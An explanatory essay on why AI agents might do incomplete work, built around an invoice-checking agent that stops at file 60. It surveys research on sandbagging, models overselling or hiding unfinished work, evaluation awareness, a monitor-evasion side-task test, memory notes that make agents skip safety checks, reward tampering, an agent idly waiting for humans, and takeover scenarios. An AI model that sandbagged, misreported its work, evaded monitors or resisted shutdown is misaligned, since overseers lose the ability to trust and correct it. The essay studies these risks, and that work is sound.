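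If a hidden omission does ten times as much damage as an open refusal, an exit is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than ten unnecessary refusals for every omission it prevents. For medical records or safety tests, the ratio could be much higher. In a short story, an omission would do little harm, and most users would rather have an imperfect draft than none.

It remains unclear whether an exit tool prevents any omissions. Researchers could find out by giving agents the same long jobs with and without the tool, and comparing how many parts they finish and how many they falsely report as done. If the exit only replaced false reports, the share of finished work would stay the same while the reports became more accurate. If agents started leaving jobs they would otherwise have finished, users would be worse off.

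Some designs would reduce the harm from a mistaken exit. Ensign and colleagues suggest short timeouts, or letting the model skip a reply without closing the conversation, so it can respond if the user calms down or changes the subject. An agent's exit tool could require a list of unfinished work. The invoice agent would then have to list the 140 files it hadn't opened, the harness could check that list against its log, and another agent could start at file 61.

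## Telling disengagement from sabotage and from ordinary failure

An agent that openly declines to check 140 invoices has at least told the company what is missing. If it stops at 60 without explanation, the company has to work out why from the logs and further runs. The possible reasons are an inability or fault, a learned habit of economising, a disengaged disposition (a tendency to put little effort into most tasks) and sabotage.

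| | Inability or fault | Habit of economising | Disengaged disposition | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could it do the rest? | No, or not reliably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breadth across tasks | Tasks that need the same tool or skill | Tasks like those where stopping early paid off in training | Most kinds of task | Tasks that affect the outcome it is pursuing |
| What it skips | Parts it can't open, read or keep track of | Late, hard or poorly checked parts | No particular parts, whatever the stakes | Parts whose omission helps that outcome |
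| Concealment | Only by mistake | Likely if training rewarded reports that looked complete | Careless reports, with little reason to hide anything | Likely |
| When asked if the work is complete | May not know, or tries again and fails | Often admits the gap and does more | Admits the gap, then does the minimum | May deny the gap or mislead |
| Who benefits | Nobody | Nobody now, though stopping once earned a better score | Nobody in particular | Whoever gains from the outcome |

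A habit and a disposition are hard to tell apart because training could produce both. But a habit should depend on cues such as a long list or a stated budget, while a disposition should appear with or without them. If almost every task triggered the habit, the agent would count as disengaged by the definition used here, with the habit as the cause.

Inability has also become harder to distinguish from disengagement and sabotage, because recent models sometimes don't report problems they have noticed. Anthropic now regards some of these apparent failures of ability as failures of alignment. It suggests that the model may be focused too narrowly on its task, or that acting on the information may be inconvenient.

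In the Redwood Research post on overselling, Greenblatt says that many of his own examples are ambiguous. A model that quietly relaxed a difficult constraint may have misunderstood it, or may not have checked because training hadn't penalised this. He suspects the behaviour comes from a mix of "subconscious" drives and rules of thumb, aided by motivated reasoning, and doesn't think it amounts to intentional sabotage or reflects coherent misaligned goals. He would call a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest, but notes that traits that go together in people may not in AIs.

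### Testing the invoice agent

The company should check the tools and settings first, because a fault there would make the later tests misleading. If a short script using the agent's own tools and permissions also fails to open invoice 61, the agent probably stopped because of a fault. The log should also show the effort level and which model answered. The agent's own explanation isn't enough, since Greenblatt found that models often called a result impossible when it was difficult but probably achievable, or blamed obstacles that weren't clearly there.

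The next step is to repeat the job in a fresh session. If the agent finishes this time, either the text of the old session had stopped it or the first run was bad luck, and one repeat can't show which. If it stops near file 60 again, the company can start another session with only files 61 to 120. If the agent checks those correctly, it can evidently handle the files, so the length of the job must be the problem.

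The results so far fit inability and habit equally well, because an agent that loses track of long jobs and one that has learned to cut them short would both do well with 60 files and badly with 200. To help separate the two explanations, the harness could show the agent an updated list of unopened files after each invoice. If the agent then finishes, it had probably been losing track. If it still stops with 140 files on the list, a habit or a disposition becomes more likely.

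Raising the tool-call limit shows whether the agent was short of calls. If it had most of them left, a higher limit should make little difference. But the company should also vary what it tells the agent, because Greenblatt's models used budgets as an excuse to finish early. It could run the job three times, stating no limit, a limit of 500 calls and a limit of 5,000, while keeping the real limit high each time. An agent that stops early only when it is told of a limit has a habit triggered by hearing about one. A disengaged agent should stop early in all three runs, but so should one that can't manage a job of this length.

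The company can then ask the model whether the work is complete. In one of Greenblatt's projects, a model wrote questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but the questions already contained the result of one step. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neatly formatted sample and didn't mention the flaw. When he asked whether there were any issues, it identified the flaw at once. An admission like this is evidence against inability, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a habit or a disposition.

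The agent's next actions are more informative. If the company tells it to continue and it checks all 140 files, a general lack of effort is a poor explanation. If it opens five more and stops again, a disengaged disposition fits better. A false "yes" is harder to interpret, because the agent may be hiding the gap or relying on a bad summary of its earlier work.

The company could test how far the behaviour extends by changing the subject and the stakes. It could replace the invoices with 200 delivery notes or 200 patient allergy records, and describe each job as either a practice exercise or real work. An agent that stops early every time is behaving as a disengaged agent would. If the agent works harder when more depends on the result, it isn't indifferent to the stakes, though describing the stakes as high is also a way of instructing it to be careful.

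Sabotage aims at an outcome, which allows a more specific prediction. Suppose file 150 is a false invoice. Neither an agent that always stops at file 60 nor one that is protecting the invoice will report it. If the company moves the invoice to position 20, the first agent will open it, while the second should find a way to skip or approve it.

The same idea works for a suspicious supplier. If five of the 200 invoices come from one supplier and the agent opens 60 files at random, it will miss all five about 16 percent of the time, so one run can't show that the agent is avoiding them. If the company shuffles the files before each run and the agent misses all five in three runs in a row, that would happen by chance only about 0.4 percent of the time. Even then, the supplier's files may be poor scans, or the agent may be refusing them because of something harmless they mention. The company can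 test this by putting the same charges into a clean file under another supplier's name.

Suspicious patterns need weighing against how likely sabotage was to begin with. Bayes' rule gives the comparison:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | sabotage) / P(result | habit)

Suppose, for illustration, that the company thinks a habit is 1,000 times as likely as sabotage, and then gets a result that is 20 times as likely under sabotage as under a habit. A habit is still 50 times as likely as sabotage. That would justify a closer look at the payments, which takes little effort, but not an accusation. When two explanations predict a result equally well, the result doesn't change their relative odds.

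### What many runs can show

Repeating a job many times separates consistent errors from inconsistent ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether AI models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They took at least 30 samples per question in most experiments and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

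Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance is how much individual attempts scatter around that average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". A value of 0 means the model fails the same way every time, and a value of 1 means its failures have no consistent direction.

For programming tasks, they recorded which tests each attempt passed and compared the list with a perfect one. The company could do the same with its invoices. If the agent checks a particular invoice in a fraction *m* of its runs, that invoice contributes (1 − m)² to the bias part and m(1 − m) to the variance. Averaging over all 200 invoices gives these results for three imaginary agents:

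| Behaviour over many runs | Error (share unchecked) | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always checks the same 60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks a different random 60 each time | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| Checks all 200 in half the runs and the first 60 in the others | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.5 |

If an agent always checks the same 60 invoices, it has some stable reason for stopping there, but the figures don't identify that reason. Unreadable files, a learned habit, a disengaged disposition and sabotage could all produce pure bias. If the agent checks a different 60 each time, it isn't avoiding particular files, which counts against both unreadable scans and a plan to protect one invoice. It seems to settle for a certain amount of work. If it finishes in half its runs, it is able to do the job, and a lasting lack of effort wouldn't explain those complete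 runs. Something that varies between runs, such as an early wrong turn, must make the difference.

The split also shows whether rerunning the job would help. If each run checks a random 60 of the 200 invoices, five runs would together miss about 34, but if every run checks the same 60, they would still miss 140.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared the shorter half of the attempts at each question or programming task with the longer half. The longer attempts were much less consistent, although accuracy was similar in both halves. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones were more consistent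 on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were about as consistent as smaller ones or less so, but this trend was noisy.

In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias shrank much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. An agent can therefore fail at a long task even if its training gave it no tendency to avoid finishing.

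These findings make erratic failure a serious alternative to disengagement as an explanation for poor work in long sessions. However, Hägele and colleagues believe that training rewarded roughly what people wanted in their tasks. Where it rewards something else, they worry that the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. Greenblatt suspects such a mismatch, in which graders reward work that only looks complete. If he is right, the behavior he observed is bias, and better models could show it more consistently. The models Hägele and colleagues tested are also several generations old.

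### Why a check halfway through says little

If failures vary from run to run, spotting a bad run early would save money. One approach is to have the agent state its confidence after every step. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this with five open models on questions that required long web searches or expert knowledge, allowing up to 80 tool calls per run. They also calculated several measures of uncertainty from the models' token probabilities.

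They scored each signal by how well it separated failed runs from successful ones, using AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a random successful run above a random failed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Confidence stated at the last step scored 0.85 on average. Halfway through a run, no signal scored above 0.60, and 90 percent of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining the signals didn't help.

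The researchers say this happens because agents keep changing direction. On one set of web questions, agents switched to a new line of search at least once in 86.8 percent of runs, and the average was 8.5 switches. In one run, the agent had to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 percent over the first four searches, but the fourth, which combined the clues, led it to the right man, and it finished at 95 percent. A harness that stopped runs when confidence fell would have ended this one just before it succeeded.

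An agent's confidence predicted the result better after its last change of direction. Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting a run finish and restarting if the final confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than intervening midway. Low confidence in the middle of a run is weak evidence of inability and no evidence of disengagement. For the invoices, counting the opened files would be more useful because it measures the missing work directly.

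### Sandbagging and the rules against it

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, usually in a test. Unlike disengagement, it is intentional and usually selective. For example, a model might do badly on a test of dangerous skills to avoid the restrictions its developer would add after a high score. A model that puts little effort into everything would also score low on that test, but it would not be sandbagging.

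Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) forbids sandbagging, which it describes as deliberately giving a worse answer "while implying that this is the best it can do". If Claude helps with all or part of a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. It may keep its reasons for declining to itself, but it shouldn't hide that it is declining. The document's list of safe behaviours also includes not "secretly withholding full effort" on tasks that Anthropic or its customers assign, and behaving the same whether or not Claude thinks it is being tested.

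The timing of an objection also matters. Anthropic compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop partway through, because unfinished work can do more harm than work never started. If the invoice agent objects to the job, it should ideally say so before opening the first file.

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, addresses the matter through rules on honesty. The October 2025 version counts deliberately withholding important information as lying by omission. The model should also be forthright about its actions, especially any that a reasonable user would find surprising. It must never covertly pursue goals in a way that affects its choice of tools or the content of its answers, unless someone with the authority to do so has explicitly instructed it to. If it makes a significant error, it should try to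 acknowledge the error immediately.

An agent that doesn't report 140 unopened invoices would fall short of both companies' standards, whatever the cause. It would be sandbagging only if it did this intentionally, which is much harder to establish. The duty to disclose missing work is therefore the more useful rule for customers, who can check the agent's report against a log without knowing its intentions.

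Only tests can show whether models follow a company's written rules. In March 2026, OpenAI published tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec. The prompts cover text-only conversations, while OpenAI measures behaviour in agentic settings internally. The public results therefore provide little evidence of how an agent would behave while working through 200 files.

### Anthropic's search for sandbagging

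Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 780 transcripts from its tests of Opus 4.8's dangerous capabilities: 240 from tests of automated AI research, 500 from automated tests of biological risk, and all 40 from another biological test. For the 500, it used a version of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because ordinary refusals would also have lowered the scores.

Claude Mythos Preview gave each transcript two scores from 0 to 10, one for signs of sandbagging (refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness) and one for concern (anything unusual or worrying). Only five transcripts scored above 1 for sandbagging or above 3 for concern, all from the same biological-risk task, and a researcher reviewed each of them.

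In four of the transcripts, the model struggled with requirements it couldn't fully satisfy together. In one of these, it prioritized the part that was easier to check, reasoning that a grader probably couldn't verify the other part. That is closer to Greenblatt's apparent-success-seeking than to sandbagging, because the model was trying to get a good score. In the fifth, the model filled a file with hundreds of copies of a trivial line of code, blamed "an editor glitch" and then wrote a proper script, which looks like an ordinary fault. Anthropic found no clear signs of deliberate sandbagging in any of the transcripts.

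Anthropic calls the check "lightweight". Even if the 780 transcripts were independent and the review caught every case, the true rate of sandbagging could still be as high as about 0.4 percent. The researcher looked only at the cases Mythos Preview had flagged, so the result depends on how well one Claude model recognises sandbagging by another. Anthropic could measure this by mixing in transcripts from a model it had told to underperform and counting how many Mythos Preview flagged.

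A transcript can also look sincere if the model holds back without writing about it. Another test in the system card gives some idea of how much a model's written reasoning reveals. Anthropic told models to complete a harmful side task alongside their main task without making a monitoring model suspicious. Opus 4.8 succeeded in just over 1 percent of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in 12 percent when the model could plan privately. At the highest effort setting, it mentioned the side task in its visible reasoning about 93 percent of the time, even though it knew the monitor could read it. Mythos Preview did so only about 21 percent of the time, so reading its reasoning offers less protection. Both models were following instructions, and a model that underperformed for its own reasons might write more or less about it.

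Even when a model clearly underperforms, its motive is hard to determine. Researchers still disagree about why OpenAI's o3 held back in some tests. It may have been trying to avoid the consequences of a high score, or it may have wrongly concluded that the user wanted a low one and tried to comply.

### Models that recognise tests

A more basic objection is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes an assessment of Meta's Muse Spark by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In its reasoning, the model named Apollo and another testing organisation, METR, and called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", which are staged to tempt a model into misbehaving. It also sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, to stay in use. This is much stronger evidence of sandbagging than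 anything Anthropic found in Opus 4.8, because the model wrote down that it suspected a test and why it underperformed.

The same post reports that METR's main concern about Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 was that the model could recognise tests. When METR reviewed the claim that Opus 4.6 can't hide misaligned goals, it rated its agreement "Uncertain".

Filtering the training data may not solve this. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes a short training run meant to make a model less likely to scheme. The researchers removed the examples in which the model showed awareness of being tested, but this awareness still increased during training. Hobbhahn expects the same for anyone who trains modern models with reinforcement learning.

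*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* presents a way to find the internal activity that goes with recognising a test, and to strengthen or weaken it while measuring the model's behaviour. When Anthropic weakened such activity in Opus 4.8, the model left out important information somewhat more often, which suggests that it is more thorough when it believes it is being tested. But in one case, weakening a meaningless pattern of activity reduced the model's remarks about tests by roughly as much as weakening the test-related activity did, so the interference itself may explain part of the change.

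A good test result rules out inability even if the model knew it was being tested, because knowing that can't give it an ability it lacks. A poor result is much less informative if the model recognised the test, since it may have been sandbagging. A model that finishes every file in a test but stops at 60 in real use might be sabotaging the work, economising or disengaged, because in all three cases it could work harder when observed.

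The invoice company can avoid some of this by studying real jobs, which its agent had less reason to treat as tests. It already has logs of every file the agent opened in past months, for both dull and important work, with and without a stated budget. Many of the comparisons described above need only those logs and time to go through them, although the jobs will differ in more ways than they would in a planned experiment. Planted files, such as the false invoice, should look like the company's ordinary paperwork.

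## Whether a lasting indifference could develop

An invoice agent that stops at file 60 today may work normally tomorrow, once somebody starts a new session or deletes a note. For indifference to last, something would have to keep the agent's effort low from one job to the next.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, offer a way to make this testable. They call a change in a model "in-context" if it disappears in a new conversation with nothing carried over, and "lasting" if it survives because it is in the weights. They also distinguish abilities (what a model can do) from dispositions (what it does when its abilities are intact). Because a model can be copied exactly, researchers could put one copy through a supposedly discouraging experience, leave the other alone, restart both and give them the same tasks:

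D = effort of the untouched copy − effort of the discouraged copy

A lasting indifference would make D positive on many kinds of task, including important ones, even though both copies could do the work. No published experiment seems to have found this result.

Indifference also differs from giving up. *Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors* (2026) simulates agents that weigh risk and reward. It describes learned helplessness as inaction because every option looks too risky, and apathy as inaction because no option looks rewarding enough. Indifference is closer to apathy. Some agents became helpless under chronic adversity, but none became apathetic under any condition.

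### Imitating weary people

The simplest argument that models could become indifferent is that the human writing they are trained on includes a great deal about burnout and doing the minimum for a bad employer. After a long and thankless session, a model might write like a worn-out employee. If that role also affects its work, its effort will fall.

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* found that repeated, unexplained rejections slightly changed what agents said in 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their stated faith in the system shifted by only about 2 to 5 percent. Unequal pay, a curt manager and threats of replacement made no big difference, which is odd if the models were imitating mistreated workers, since people complain about all of these. The researchers suggest that agents whose views shift this way might shirk, but they had not yet tested it.

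In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt writes that models tend to go along with the tone of what they read, and that they behave worse after seeing bad behaviour in earlier outputs. This is his impression from using the models, without a controlled comparison.

Even a clear drop in effort would not show that the model had become weary. Schulz and Scheuber discuss a study in which GPT-4 scored as highly anxious on a clinical questionnaire after reading about events such as a car accident or an ambush. They asked three models from other companies to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts. The models predicted both the direction and the size of the rise, so the original result could reflect either something like anxiety or a likely continuation of the story. The same check would work for boredom. Before running a tedious session, researchers could ask other models how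 much a person's effort would fall afterwards, then compare the prediction with the result.

A model causes the invoice company the same trouble whether it is playing a bored clerk or is somehow bored. But a role that exists only in the session's text ends with the session. Models also don't reproduce every human reaction described in their training data. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) repeated a classic experiment in which people who couldn't stop a noise later failed to escape one they could have stopped. Language-model agents didn't show this effect until the researchers added a separate model of emotion.

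Training could make a role last. Schulz and Scheuber describe a reasoning model rewarded for giving incorrect advice. After this training, its reasoning more often mentioned characters such as DAN, a rule-breaking persona from attempts to get around safety rules. Rewards for careless work might strengthen a slacker character in the same way. Researchers could test this by rewarding careless work on one kind of task, looking for lower effort on unrelated tasks, and then suppressing the internal activity associated with the character. If the effort returned, the character was probably responsible.

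### Notes that discourage the next session

An agent with a memory file doesn't need new weights to carry a habit forward. Suppose *x* is the amount by which a discouraging session lowers effort, and each session writes a note for the next. If each handover multiplies the effect by *a*, then after *n* handovers the effect is:

xₙ = aⁿ × x₀

If *a* is 0.5, about 3 percent of the effect remains after five handovers. If *a* is 1, the effect never fades, and above 1 it grows. The argument applies to an agent that writes its own notes and reads them automatically, and it holds only if *a* is at least 1.

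The follow-up to the overwork experiment tested a single handover, over 320 sessions. The change in attitudes persisted, but the experiment can't show whether it would last through ten handovers. The notes rarely mentioned politics and mostly described the working conditions. In one note, Gemini 3 Pro warned its successor about arbitrary rules and "the frustration of being unheard", then advised it to "simply execute the task as given". A successor that followed this advice would still do all the work, even with a gloomy note in its context window.

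*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that notes can reduce effort. The researchers had agents do small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the agent wrote a note for later sessions. The researchers loaded these notes into new sessions with much more serious tasks, where asking the user or running a check would have revealed a problem. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1 percent of the time. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66 to 81 percent of runs and Opus in 35 to 58 percent, depending on the tasks. In one example, the agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

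In another version, the user asked the agent to prioritise speed on the current chore. Only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to that chore, and most described it as a standing goal. Sonnet then skipped the safety check 72 percent of the time on coding tasks where it could have run the check itself.

The notes therefore tend to be broader than the original requests. Liang and colleagues compared 599 of the permission notes with the original instructions and rated 93 percent of the notes as broader. Repeated rewriting could add to this. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates, but does not measure, how a mild preference can become stronger each time software summarises it. If a remark such as "this job was tedious" grew stronger in the same way, *a* would be above 1.

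Stored personality traits have similar effects. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of traits such as impatience or concern about cost, then tested them on tasks where the traits were irrelevant. The models chose worse tool settings 38 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 12 percent when the memories were neutral.

Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Agon*, describe something that looks more like discouragement. Agon is a research system in which AI agents propose, run and review experiments, and it keeps a record of each project's decisions and failures. After agents repeatedly abandoned a project, the agent that assigns the work began to treat further action as futile. It said it was waiting for a human decision, though none was needed, and the system lost a night of computing time. At other times, the system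 declared a project ready to write up before the key experiments were finished.

Sun and colleagues call these "motivation failures" and attribute them to a lack of intrinsic drive. They report no comparison with a system that had the same goal but no record of failure, so other explanations are possible, such as the model reasonably concluding after several failures that the idea was bad. A better test would be to give one copy of the agent the real history and another the same history with the failures removed, then count how many experiments each tries.

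Notes can also make models more demanding. When users complained to Liang and colleagues' agents about careless feedback, the resulting notes led Opus 4.7 to find fault with 60 percent of sound arguments, up from about 1 percent. So memory doesn't push agents towards idleness in particular. The company can also end the effect at once by deleting the file. Reading the file is a less reliable safeguard, because Liang and colleagues found that how broad a note seemed didn't consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely.

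### Loss of plasticity

Long training can reduce a neural network's ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This could also affect models that keep training after their release. Loss of plasticity is different from forgetting, in which a network loses something it has already learned.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained small language models on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they took a copy of the model and taught it Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight. They plotted the copy's prediction error as it learned and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is larger when learning is slower. The change since the first cycle is:

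100 × (AUCₖ / AUC₁ − 1)

A model that learned Vietnamese 1 percent less efficiently after cycle *k* than after the first would score 1. Most of the larger models improved for a while because knowing other languages helped them. Eventually all of them got worse, including the largest, which had 314 million weights, not counting the table that represents its vocabulary.

The causes of the loss of plasticity are still in dispute, but the researchers found several changes inside the models. The weights tended to grow, which may reduce the effect of each new update. Some units became almost inactive. In one model, more than 95 percent of the units in a single layer had less than 1 percent of that layer's average activity. Some attention heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. The researchers call these heads "lazy", a technical term that refers only to this even spread. No single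 change matched the loss of plasticity in every model.

Larger models lost plasticity later. The researchers estimate the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline starts as:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

*P* is the number of weights outside the vocabulary table. For a billion weights, *T* is about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. Doubling the model's size delays the decline by about 77 percent, so size alone doesn't prevent it. These figures are extrapolated from models far smaller than commercial ones, and the measured effects were small. Possible remedies include limiting the growth of the weights and resetting inactive units.

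Loss of plasticity reduces a model's ability to learn, whereas indifference is a disposition. A model that learns Vietnamese slowly may still check all 200 invoices, because it already knows how. A model could also learn well and still have a habit of stopping early. If a model acquired that habit and then lost plasticity, however, its developers would need more training to correct it. A model that lost plasticity first would be slower to acquire the habit.

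### A test of learned helplessness

In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) tested more directly whether futile work has a lasting effect on a model's weights. The experiment copies a famous one in which some dogs could stop electric shocks by pressing a panel, while their partners received the same shocks but could not stop them. Most of the helpless partners later failed to escape shocks even when they could.

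Schulz trained pairs of copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on a game in which the model chose A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward for choosing B and then A. Its partner received the same rewards in the same order, regardless of its own choices. Choosing B first carried a penalty of 0.2 for both copies, to represent the effort of pressing the panel.

The copies with control chose the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 games, while their partners did so in only 634. The partners mostly learned to avoid the penalty, and in 2,369 games they chose A twice. This looks like withdrawal, but it was also the best strategy, because effort made no difference to their rewards.

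Schulz then kept only the weights and taught the copies a new game in which their choices did matter. If lacking control had done lasting damage, the partners should have learned more slowly than reference copies that had received no rewards. They learned slightly faster, by 0.56 points, a difference that chance could explain, so lacking control did little or no harm to later learning. Having control did help, and the copies that had it did better than the reference copies by 3.81 points.

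The result is evidence against the idea that unrewarded work makes a model passive, at least for a small model, a simple game and 64 training updates. It measures how fast the model learns, not how much effort it puts into tasks it can already do. Schulz suggests that graders whose scores depend partly on chance could slow a large model's later learning, but nobody has tested this in commercial training.

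### Agents that supply their own reward

An agent might also neglect its work because it has found an easier source of reward. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a theoretical agent with a "delusion box", a device that lets it change its inputs before it receives them. The agent can set the box to always show the highest possible reward, whatever is happening in its environment.

Suppose the reward at each time *t* is at most 1 and *wₜ* is the weight the agent gives to that time. Honest work and the box are then worth:

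work = Σ wₜ × E[rₜ]  
box = Σ wₜ

*E[rₜ]* is the expected reward from working, which can't exceed 1. Using the box is therefore at least as good as any honest plan, and better whenever the work might earn less than 1. An invoice agent with such a box would have no reason to open any files.

Although the agent is indifferent to the invoices, it would still have a reason to keep itself running and to prevent anyone from unplugging the box. If *Sₜ* is the chance that the agent is still working properly at time *t*, the box is worth Σ wₜ × Sₜ, so the agent gains by raising *Sₜ*. Ring and Orseau concluded that under reasonable conditions, this agent behaves as though its only task were to survive.

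The argument assumes that the agent chooses actions by predicting a future reward signal and knows how to control that signal. Ring and Orseau found that an agent built to gain knowledge would avoid the box, since it would learn nothing about the world from false inputs. An agent that judges possible futures by what happens to the invoices, rather than by what its inputs will show, would also reject the box because the invoices would remain unchecked.

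Most deployed language models don't fit the assumption well. They receive rewards during training but usually not while working for a customer, so there is usually no reward signal to take over. But training can teach a related habit. Schulz and Scheuber cite a study by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks where they could earn the reward without doing the work. The models later rewrote a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward, though rarely. To test for indifference, researchers could let a model set its own score and see whether it still finishes the job.

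### Goals that stop making sense

In another theoretical argument, the agent keeps its goal but can no longer apply it. Peter de Blanc pointed out in 2011 that a goal depends on a particular picture of the world. If the agent replaces that picture with a better one, the new picture may not include the things its goal refers to. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

De Blanc's proposed remedy was to match the states in the new picture with those in the old one that behave most similarly, and carry the values across. In simplified form:

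U_new(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) × U_old(s)

Here φ(s | s′) is how strongly the new state *s′* corresponds to the old state *s*. Suppose the invoice agent values a checked invoice at 1 and an unchecked one at 0, and the company then replaces invoices with automatic payments. If a reviewed payment corresponds to a checked invoice with strength 0.9, and an unreviewed payment does so with strength 0.1, reviewing payments is still worthwhile. If both correspond with strength 0.5, reviewed and unreviewed payments have the same value, so the agent gains nothing by reviewing. Even a tiny penalty for acting would then make it stop.

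This assumes the agent has a fixed formal goal and can replace its picture of the world. A language model usually gets its goal as a sentence, which it can reinterpret or ask about. A person given the same instruction after the change would probably work out that the company now wants someone to review the payments. A bad match could also make the agent work hard at the wrong thing, so the crisis wouldn't necessarily make it idle. Researchers could test for the effect by changing how the company's records work halfway through a job and measuring whether the agent adapts, asks or stops.

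### Agents designed to seek shutdown

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose building an AI whose only final goal is its own shutdown. Such an AI would have less reason to resist people who wanted to switch it off. If it became capable enough to escape its limits, it might use that ability to shut itself down, which would warn its developers.

People would get useful work out of an agent that wants to be shut down by allowing the shutdown only after it finished a task. Suppose shutdown is worth 1 to the agent, and each step of delay multiplies that value by 0.99. If it must work for 100 steps first, it gets 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If it could frighten its operators into switching it off after 10 steps, it would get about 0.90, so it would have a reason to frighten them. Goldstein and Robinson discuss this danger, which critics had already raised,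 and argue that developers can manage it.

The proposed agent has one strong preference, which is to be shut down, so it is a poor model of indifference. It would work hard if that were the quickest way to be shut down. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce this goal.

### Why most agents would keep working

The theoretical arguments also have to contend with an older one on the other side. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to keep itself running, gather resources and improve its abilities. Those reasons also favour work. If *p(n)* is the chance of reaching the goal after *n* steps, *V* is the value of reaching it and *c* is the cost of a step, another step is worthwhile when:

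V × (p(n + 1) − p(n)) > c

If extra steps have no downside, the agent should keep going as long as there is any chance of improvement. An agent with 200 correct invoices could always check them again. It stops only if it places little value on the goal, sees no way to improve its chances, or continuing has a downside. Training can introduce such a downside, for instance through a penalty on length.

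This argument assumes that the agent consistently pursues a goal, which current models often don't. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent as tasks got longer. A model can stop simply because it has lost track of the task, even when it has every reason to continue.

Indifference is also less likely because models don't get physically tired and most deployed models have fixed weights, but the weights may not stay fixed. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* mentions that a company called Adaption Labs had just raised $50 million to build models that learn continuously. Greenblatt expects companies will probably train models on real customers' tasks, partly to fix the habits he complains about.

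Commercial pressure should remove the most obvious cases of low effort. A customer who sees 140 unopened files will complain or switch to another product, and the developer has a clear failure to train against. But customers may never notice a false report, so low effort is most likely to survive when it still produces a convincing one. Greenblatt doubts that commercial incentives alone will fix the harder-to-measure versions of the problem.

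### How dangerous lazy AI would be

Some people who doubt that AI could wipe out humanity take comfort in the thought that badly behaved AI would be lazy. They expect training to produce models that cut corners, flatter their users and lie about their work, because this takes less effort than doing the work well. They agree that such models would be misaligned, but point out that most human lies serve small purposes, like getting a day off.

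On this view, a model with vast ambitions would waste resources on distant plans and lose out to one that concentrated on pleasing its users today. Taking over the world is also extremely difficult and risky, so a lazy model would choose something easier. Terrorists who asked it for a weapon would get an impressive description of one that didn't work, and their failure would warn everyone else. Progress would be slow in fields where good work is hard to tell from bad, but could be fast in mathematics, where programs can check the answers.

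Those who make this argument still expect serious harm. A government that relied on low-effort models could see all its statistics improve while its services got worse. A charity could pay for falsified results.

Greenblatt thinks the habits he describes would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved them, and one of his reasons doesn't depend on the model having any ambition. He expects developers to hand most AI safety research over to AIs, probably in a rush. Much of that research is confusing and hard to check, and he finds that models try least on that kind of work. He calls one possible result "Slopolis", in which very capable AIs produce poor work that looks good, perhaps without being aware of it. If that work included the safety plan for a more powerful system, that system could be dangerous even if the model that wrote the plan was not.

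An appendix to the Redwood Research post, written mostly by Alex Mallen, describes a more direct danger. If companies train models on long, real projects and score them on how the results look months later, a model could learn to protect its apparent success over longer and longer periods, for example by tampering with records or with the code that scores it. A capable enough model might eventually find that taking control from people was the most reliable way to keep its score high. The appendix acknowledges many complications, and Greenblatt doesn't think current models have coherent goals of this kind.

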